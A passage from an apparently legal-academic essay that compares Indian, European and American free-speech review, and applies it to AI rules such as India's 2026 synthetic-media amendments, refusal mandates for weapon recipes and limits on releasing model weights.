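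His caution about American law has some support. In *Arup Bhuyan v. State of Assam* (2023), the Supreme Court overruled an earlier decision that had followed *Brandenburg* (the Ku Klux Klan case) without considering how Indian law differs. But *Shreya Singhal* is an Indian precedent that binds every High Court, even if its judges drew on American cases. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* criticizes the judgment for "paying lip service to Article 19's limits".

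X also lost because Article 19 protects only citizens and X is an American company. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) objects that Article 14, which guarantees equality before the law, does protect foreign companies. Indian judges use Article 14 to review arbitrary government action, so X could challenge officials' discretion without claiming a speech right.

X appealed in November 2025, as did DigiPub, an association of Indian news sites, which does not face X's citizenship problem. Kamra and a senior lawyer, Haresh Jagtiani, brought separate cases in the Bombay High Court. On July 22, 2026, the Supreme Court stayed all four cases while it considered the government's request that it hear them instead, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The Bombay court then adjourned its cases indefinitely, Free Press Journal's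 *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die* reports. The stay did not apply to the portal itself, and in August X asked the Gujarat High Court to change a direction that X join Sahyog (LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026)).

The Bombay and Karnataka results do not strictly contradict each other, because the fact-check unit would have judged whether statements about the government were true, while a Sahyog notice is supposed to identify material that is already illegal. But the judges began from very different assumptions, with Patel and Chandurkar worried about how officials might use the power and Nagaprasanna about what platforms do without supervision.

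On October 5, 2026, another High Court, that of Punjab and Haryana, set aside a police notice that had made Facebook block a news company's page. The officer who sent the notice was too junior under the rules, and nobody had told the company about it. Justice Tribhuvan Dahiya left the takedown power in place but required officials to send the user a copy of the notice, according to Bar and Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*.

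### The 2026 rules on synthetic content

On February 10, 2026, the government amended the IT Rules again to cover "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material that a computer has created or altered so that it seems authentic. The definition excludes routine edits such as camera filters (GALA's *India's 2026 IT Rules Amendment*). Lawful synthetic material needs a prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata showing its origin. The largest platforms must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer by technical means (Chambers and Partners' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026*).

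The amendment also shortened several deadlines, which apply to posts made without AI as well. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* lists the new deadlines.

| Duty | Earlier limit | Limit since February 20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove material after a court order or valid government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Act on complaints about certain content, such as intimate images or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
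| Act on other urgent complaints | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve ordinary complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The rules also contain a refusal mandate. Services that let people generate synthetic media must use technical measures to stop users from making unlawful material, including material about preparing explosives or weapons. Because the definition of synthetic media covers only sound and pictures, this duty does not apply to a bomb recipe that a chatbot writes as text.

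A challenger would probably begin with the rules' legal basis, since ministers made them under a statute about platforms' immunity that does not mention labels for AI content. Another difficulty is that no listed ground for restricting speech plainly covers a harmless, realistic video of someone's late grandfather, although decency covers fake nudes and defamation covers many fake videos of politicians. The government's best answer is *Union of India v. Motion Picture Association* (1999), in which the Supreme Court let the state make cinemas show short educational films. The court held that compelled speech does not violate the right to free speech if it helps people make informed decisions. If a label does this, the government may not need a listed ground.

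Labels should pass the suitability stage even if some users lie about their uploads. They also have a good chance of passing the necessity stage, because the government dropped its draft requirement that a label fill 10% of the image (Singh, 2026, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*).

The three-hour deadline is harder to defend. Officials say that 36 hours was too slow once a post had gone viral. That is persuasive for a rumour that could start a riot, but much less so for a post that allegedly defames a minister. A milder rule could apply the short deadline only to urgent dangers. In its Avia decision, France's Constitutional Council struck down a one-hour deadline for removing terrorist material on an official's order, because a platform could not get a judge's ruling in time. Having three hours instead of one makes little practical difference to an Indian platform's chances of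 getting such a ruling.

At the balancing stage, a court would have to estimate how much lawful speech the platforms remove because they are rushed. Under Dahiya's ruling, users would learn what happened, which would reduce that harm, but they would learn it only after the post had been removed.

No court appears to have ruled on the labelling duty, and the current lawsuits concern automated blocking. In November 2026 the Delhi High Court asked for responses to a petition by the legal news site LiveLaw, which wants two Instagram videos about Supreme Court proceedings restored (LiveLaw, 2026). The same month, an official of the Indian Youth Congress, the youth wing of an opposition party, alleged that Meta was using the politician Rahul Gandhi's name and photographs as keywords to block posts. He is challenging Rule 4(4), which requires large platforms to use automated tools to find and block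 certain content (Thapliyal, *Indian Youth Congress Moves Delhi High Court Against Alleged Blocking*, 2026). Meta opposed the petition on December 3 (Jha, *Meta opposes Youth Congress petition in Delhi HC*). If the allegation is true, it would be strong evidence on whether the rule is necessary, because a filter that blocks posts for containing a politician's name would block campaign speeches as well as deepfakes.

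### Public order, security of the State and catastrophic risk

India's list of grounds for restricting speech does not include public safety, but the Supreme Court has read part of it into "public order". In *Superintendent, Central Prison v. Ram Manohar Lohia* (1960), the Court equated public order with "public safety and tranquillity" and reserved the security of the State for graver upheavals such as war and revolution. A chemical attack on a city would disturb public order, and an attack that killed thousands or shut down the power grid could threaten the security of the State.

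The connection between the speech and the attack is harder to show. Lohia, a socialist politician, had urged farmers not to pay higher irrigation charges. The court struck down the law used against him because the link between unpaid charges and disorder was too remote. In *S. Rangarajan v. P. Jagjivan Ram* (1989), which concerned a film about caste quotas, the court said speech must be as dangerous as a "spark in a powder keg". A weapon recipe might lead to an attack only after months of laboratory work. If judges take "proximate" to mean soon, that delay is a problem for a refusal mandate in India, as it is under *Brandenburg*. If they take it to mean a short causal chain, the government can argue that a working recipe gives an attacker what they lack and that nobody still has to be persuaded to act.

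The second reading seems better for instructions, because the delay comes from the work involved and not from doubt about what the recipe is for. That reading would support a narrow mandate on weapons of mass destruction, but it would give much less support to Salib's buffer zone around rat poison and tear gas, where more steps separate the answer from a catastrophe. It would provide no obvious basis for a rule against bad medical advice, however many people the advice harmed.

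A rule on training or releasing models could avoid Article 19(2)'s list if judges saw it as regulating business, since the government would then need to show only that it served the interests of the general public. But the Supreme Court rejected a crude version of this argument in *Sakal Papers v. Union of India* (1962). The government had tied a newspaper's price to its number of pages and defended this as a way to protect small papers from unfair competition. The court struck the scheme down because it directly reduced what newspapers could publish and how many people could read them. A licence that depended on whether a model could break into computers would have a fair chance of counting as business regulation, but one that depended on what the model told its users would probably have to satisfy Article 19(2).

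## The scholarly dispute over which method suits AI safety law

Many American scholars think proportionality leaves too much to the judge, and disagreements like the one between the Bombay judges over India's fact-check unit make them distrust it. Supporters of the method answer that American judges have just as much discretion but hide it in their choice of category. Most of these scholars write about speech law in general and don't discuss AI safety. Their arguments fit some AI rules well and others badly.

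### Arguments for weighing interests openly

Jamal Greene, a law professor at Columbia, made a prominent case for proportionality in his 2018 article *Rights as Trumps?* The title refers to the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's comparison of rights to trump cards that beat ordinary policy goals. Greene objects that when both sides have a serious claim, a judge who treats rights as trumps has to pretend that one side has no right. He opens with the case of a Colorado baker who refused for religious reasons to make a wedding cake for a gay couple. Greene accepts that trumps may suit cases in which a government acts out of bigotry, intolerance or corruption. He prefers proportionality when a government is trying in good faith, perhaps clumsily, to solve a real problem.

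A judge would have to decide whether a law was made in good faith before choosing the test. A ban on nerve agent recipes looks like a good-faith measure, unlike a ban on chatbot answers that embarrass a minister, but a government that wanted to silence critics would call its law a safety measure.

Tsesis is more concerned with companies. He thinks categorical rules have let businesses use the First Amendment to defeat privacy laws and other ordinary regulation. He defends Breyer's approach, under which judges would stay strict about political speech and defer more on commercial rules. A disclosure law like SB 53 would have a good chance of surviving under that approach.

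G.S. Hans, of Cornell Law School, argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the Supreme Court already balances competing interests without admitting it. In *Paxton*, the Court distinguished burdening adults' access to speech from banning it, although it had held in 2000 that the government gets no extra latitude when a law is a burden rather than a ban. In *TikTok*, it upheld a law that the government had two motives for passing, but examined only the content-neutral one. Hans thinks this approach lets judges choose which motives to investigate, and he wants the Court to balance openly.

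*Governing Online Speech* (Douek 2021) discusses social media companies, whose problems are closer to those of a chatbot developer. In March 2020 Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop profiteering. Its automated systems then blocked volunteers sewing masks for hospitals, while scammers' advertisements got through. Douek argues that moderation at this scale always produces both kinds of mistake, so a platform has to choose which kind it prefers and how many it will accept. She calls this the principle of probability and pairs it with proportionality.

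Rigid categories also produced odd results at Facebook. Its moderators once followed a rule that protected white men from hate speech but not Black children, because sex and race were protected categories and childhood was not. Douek thinks proportionality would make a company state the interests it is weighing and consider milder responses than deletion, such as a warning label or reduced circulation.

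Douek's account is useful for refusal mandates, since a model that answers millions of questions will wrongly refuse some and wrongly answer others. But Douek is describing choices by private companies. If a legislature sets the acceptable error rate, the state is deciding how much lawful speech to lose, and an American judge would ask what justifies losing any. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) later urged lawmakers to focus less on individual mistakes and more on how companies design their systems. Testing and reporting duties fit that advice better than penalties for single answers.

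### Arguments for fixed rules

Stone (2026) recounts in *Schauer's Free Speech Comparativism* that Frederick Schauer traced the American dislike of balancing to "a culture of extreme distrust". Americans fear that officials will misjudge how dangerous speech is, so they also distrust any test that lets officials or judges weigh the danger. But a fixed rule will sometimes protect speech that does real harm. Schauer added that the Supreme Court also has a practical reason to avoid balancing, because it hears a tiny share of the cases people bring to it and needs rules that other courts can apply without its help.

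Schauer was less sure that the difference between the two methods would last. In another essay, he suggested that judges with strict rules tend to soften them, while judges with loose standards gradually make their own rules. In *Freedom of Expression Adjudication in Europe and America*, he also thought the differences were smaller than they looked. Twenty years later, Stone checked Schauer's prediction that the methods would converge and found little convergence. Canada's Supreme Court started to develop fixed versions of its test in the 1980s and 1990s, stricter for criminal justice and looser for labour relations and commerce, but then went back to insisting that everything depends on context.

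Stone cites *Paxton* as an example of courts still applying American rules, while Hans cites it as evidence that the Court evades them. Hans is more convincing about *Paxton* itself, because the courts disagreed on the tier of scrutiny. But Stone's view fits the election deepfake cases better, because the judges in California and Montana decided them largely as one would expect from those rules.

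Other defenders of rules worry about judges' politics. Tsesis's chapter *US Formalism and EU Proportionality Alternative* (2020) reports that the law professor James Weinstein fears balancing would lead to "ideological bias" and weaken protection against content regulation. Floyd Abrams, a First Amendment lawyer, complains that Breyer reads the Amendment much as European courts read a more limited right. *Proportionality in the Age of Populism* argues against Greene that proportionality may not be the best doctrine for the United States.

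Barthold applies the argument about distrust to AI. He asks progressives to picture chatbot answers controlled by Donald Trump, and conservatives to picture Gemini's "ruthlessly diverse" images as a government mandate. He compares a state-controlled model to a Soviet library in which officials keep replacing the history books, except that officials could change a model faster and without anyone seeing what was removed. FIRE, the free speech group, likewise wants courts to apply existing First Amendment rules to AI as they would to older media.

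This warning is more persuasive against a mandate to refuse "harmful" content than against one limited to a short list of weapons, which a new administration could not easily redefine. Barthold also argues that the possibility of a superhuman AI wanting to harm people is too speculative to guide the law, and that a more powerful government would only give such an AI more to seize. This argument does not address a person who uses an ordinary model to plan a poisoning.

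### Proposals in between

Some scholars would mix the two methods. Jackson (2015), in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, favours more proportionality across American law, partly because it gives courts and legislatures a common way to argue about rights, but she thinks free speech can benefit from categorical presumptions. Girgis (2025) argues that balancing is unavoidable for open-ended rights such as speech, because nobody can say in advance which important laws such a right might block. He concludes that judges have to settle the right's scope over time. Model weights are a good example, because nobody who wrote or first interpreted the First Amendment could have had a view on them.

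Valeska has the most detailed proposal, a single standard for every kind of intermediate scrutiny. A court would go through four steps:

1. **Interest.** The government names a precise aim that has nothing to do with censorship, and explains how the harm arises.
2. **Proof.** It supports with evidence its claim that the rule will materially reduce the harm. A prediction can be enough if the evidence supports it.
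3. **Burden.** The court works out who loses what, including privacy and compliance costs, and whether any substitute would reach the same audience.
4. **Alternatives.** The government explains why milder measures would not work about as well, though it need not rule out every conceivable one.

Suppose a state requires everyone who uses a frontier model to prove their identity first. The duty applies whatever the person asks, so a court might well treat it as content-neutral. Valeska would consider "public safety" too vague an interest, but tracing people who use models to plan attacks would probably be precise enough. The state would need evidence that attackers use these models and that identity checks would deter or expose them. The court would then consider the risk that someone steals the records, and that some people would stop asking about an illness or an abusive partner because their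 name was attached. Valeska criticises *Paxton* for treating this kind of fear as mere embarrassment. Finally, the state would have to explain why it could not check only users who want help with laboratory work or hacking. That narrower rule would burden fewer people, but it would depend on the subject of the request, so it might lead to strict scrutiny. Valeska's standard therefore leaves states with an incentive to regulate more speech in order to look neutral.

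Valeska would also let a court relax a step if the government's proof is classified, provided the court says which step and why. That would improve on *TikTok*, in which the justices relaxed several steps at once without saying so.

Valeska rejects some rival reforms. Under one, courts would ask whether a speech law resembles laws from early American history, as the Supreme Court now does for gun laws. Valeska objects that this history offers little guidance on digital technology, and that judges would have to choose which old laws count as similar. John Inazu, another law professor, would apply strict scrutiny to nearly all speech laws but require only a reasonable fit. Valeska answers that judges would then either strike down a lot of routine regulation or get used to approving laws under a test meant to be nearly impossible to pass. Ashutosh Bhagwat proposed in 2007 to give each area of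 speech law its own test. Valeska thinks this made sense then but would now undo courts' progress towards a common method.

Salib would keep the existing tests but change which one applies. If AI outputs are not fully protected speech, a refusal mandate can avoid strict scrutiny even though it singles out a subject. Valeska's proposal cannot achieve this because it applies only after a court has chosen intermediate scrutiny. But the two ideas could work together. A judge who accepted Salib's view that a model is sometimes a tool for speech would apply intermediate scrutiny, and Valeska's four steps would make that review fairly demanding. The result would be close to what a European court does, without replacing American doctrine.

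### Do safety laws survive more often under proportionality?

Nobody appears to have compared how often similar speech laws survive in American and European courts; existing studies look at one system at a time. Adam Winkler's 2006 study of the federal court decisions that applied strict scrutiny from 1990 to 2003 found that the challenged law survived in 30% of all cases and 22% of free speech cases. So laws survive strict scrutiny in the lower courts more often than Justice Thomas's single example from the Supreme Court suggests. In Valeska's data on intermediate scrutiny, governments won 60% of appeals. The gap suggests that how a court classifies a law matters a great deal, but the two studies cover different years and courts, and governments probably write worse laws when they set out to restrict a particular subject.

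European figures are even harder to compare. The Strasbourg court has found a violation in more than four-fifths of its judgments since 1959, counting all rights together. It also rejects the great majority of complaints before judgment, so the ones left are mostly strong. The gap between that rate and Valeska's 40% therefore doesn't show that European judges are far tougher on governments.

Tobacco offers a better comparison, because many governments have regulated the same product for the same reason. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck down picture warnings on American cigarette packets, finding no evidence that they would reduce smoking. The EU's Court of Justice upheld larger warnings in 2016. But in 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld a revised American set as factual and uncontroversial, so courts using the categorical approach have both struck down and upheld picture warnings.

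Canada's experience shows why win rates mislead. After losing *RJR-MacDonald* in 1995, parliament passed a new law that allowed some factual advertising to adults but banned lifestyle advertising and advertising that appealed to children. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in 2007. Stone describes Canadian judicial review as a dialogue in which parliament can usually respond to a defeat with a better law. Stone thinks proportionality suits this dialogue because the court explains what was wrong with the law. American legislatures also respond to legal challenges. Congress rewrote the Stolen Valor Act, and Colorado replaced its AI law while xAI's lawsuit was pending.

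Legislatures also adjust laws to the rulings they expect, before anyone sues. Hans writes that anyone drafting an American law on information or data has to ask whether it will survive the Supreme Court. SB 53 lets companies set their own danger thresholds, which makes the law easier to defend, whether or not that was the legislature's reason. A count of court rulings would leave out the stricter law that California never passed, as well as European laws that are broader because their drafters expected tolerant judges.

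Proportionality review probably does make it easier to uphold a law that singles out dangerous answers. The narrow refusal mandate would be hard to defend under strict scrutiny and much easier to defend in Strasbourg or Luxembourg. But proportionality could make other laws harder to uphold. If an American court decided that model weights are not speech, the government could restrict them for almost any rational reason, while a European court would probably still ask whether the restriction was necessary. A badly designed law can also fail proportionality review, as the Avia ruling showed.

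### Do judges adapt better to fast technical change?

Proportionality depends on facts, so a judge can treat the same law differently as models change. A ban on releasing weights might be excessive while the best open models are harmless, but necessary once they can run a cyberattack on their own. A categorical rule would not change with the models. Barthold thinks that is a virtue because he expects the panic about AI to look as foolish as earlier panics about comic books and video games.

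Flexible review makes planning harder for developers, though. A company that starts training a model now wants to know whether it may release the model next year. If the answer depends on what a judge will then think of the evidence, its lawyers can only guess. Critics of proportionality have objected to its unpredictability for decades, and the objection matters more when a product takes months to build and is very expensive.

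Litigation is slow under either method. *Anuradha Bhasin* took five months to produce a list of conditions for internet shutdowns, and *Poland v. Parliament and Council* took almost three years. By the time a court decides that a safeguard is adequate, people may have found several ways around it. Courts that use categorical rules can also adapt to new facts. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court departed from its 2004 ruling on filtering software partly because the internet had changed so much. Proportionality probably makes it easier for a judge to consider new facts, but review clauses and expiry dates in the statute would do more than either method to keep AI law current.

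### Does proportionality protect dissent less?

Reason's *Should Free Speech Pessimists Look to Europe?* collects examples of European laws that would horrify most American judges. Danish protesters burned an effigy of their prime minister in 2021 and got 40 days in prison for threatening her. France used a 2021 law to ban more than 30 groups, including an environmental activist collective. In Hamburg, six police officers came to a man's home to seize his devices after he called a local politician a "dick" on Twitter.

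None of these cases involved AI, and courts later reversed two of the measures as disproportionate. In 2022 a Hamburg court ruled the search unlawful, and in 2023 France's highest administrative court cancelled the ban on the environmental collective. Proportionality review therefore worked, but only after the police had searched the man's home and the government had tried to dissolve the group. An American rule protecting such insults would have given the police less reason to search the home.

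These examples also don't separate method from substance. Denmark and Germany punish some insults and threats that the United States does not, and they could do so with either kind of test. Schauer likewise attributed the general difference between the systems largely to experience and to different commitments about what speech deserves protection. American courts have also failed dissenters, including the defendants in *Dennis* and the human rights group in *Holder*.

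On balance, the claim is right about extreme or insulting opinions, which American courts protect more reliably than European courts do. For AI, this difference matters most if a safety law expands from weapons to "extremism" or "misinformation". A European court might well narrow such a law, while an American court would probably strike it down entirely.

Mei and Sag (2025), in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, doubt European lawmakers' frequent claim that their AI rules protect fundamental rights. They compare EU and American rules on data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, employment and misinformation, and argue that the EU uses the language of rights to manage risk and keep its institutions stable. They do not claim that the American model is better. Their argument concerns why the EU legislates, not how its judges review the results, so a court could still enforce the Charter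 strictly against the AI Act. But it gives courts a good reason not to assume that lawmakers have weighed free speech just because a preamble mentions it.

### What a switch would cost and what it would bring

If American courts adopted proportionality, the biggest loss would be the presumption against content-based laws. The government would still have to justify its law, but singling out a subject to restrict would no longer count heavily against it, and might even count in its favour. Speakers would lose most where the danger is frightening and the evidence is thin, because judges are most tempted to find a restriction reasonable in those cases.

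The strong bar on prior restraint would weaken as well. A researcher with a paper on a flaw in a model's safeguards could face a temporary order against publication, like those in the *Spycatcher* case, while the courts considered the risk. Some people would welcome a short delay if the developer had not yet fixed the flaw.

Under proportionality review, companies would fear losing the ability to challenge whole laws early. They need not lose it, because early review depends on how a country organises its courts, and France and India both combine it with proportionality. Predictability would be harder to keep, though companies may feel they have less of it to lose after watching judges disagree about tiers of scrutiny in *Paxton* and about commercial speech in the disclosure cases.

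Under proportionality review, courts would give fuller reasons. An American opinion can end once the judge has decided that a law is content-based, so the legislature may learn little about what would have been acceptable. A proportionality judgment normally has to discuss the alternatives, which gives the next drafter a starting point. Judges would also find it easier to choose a remedy that falls between upholding a law and striking it down. For example, they could uphold a law requiring AI systems to refuse certain questions, on condition that verified scientists can get answers.

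Proportionality review would not by itself give users the kind of protection against companies found in the German Facebook rulings. American courts could apply the method to governments and leave the state action doctrine unchanged. To protect users from companies, courts would also have to give up that doctrine, or Congress would have to pass something like Article 14(4) of the Digital Services Act.

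Under proportionality review, courts would consider claims from some speakers whom the American categories exclude. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a Los Angeles prosecutor said his superiors punished him for a memo warning that a search warrant rested on false statements. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the memo, because he had written it as part of his job. Two years later, in *Guja v. Moldova*, the European Court of Human Rights protected an official who had leaked letters suggesting that politicians were interfering with prosecutors, after weighing the public's interest in the letters against the harm to his employer. If a US agency dismissed a scientist who tests AI models for warning in an official report that one of them was dangerous, she might have a claim under a whistleblower statute, but *Garcetti* would rule out a First Amendment claim.
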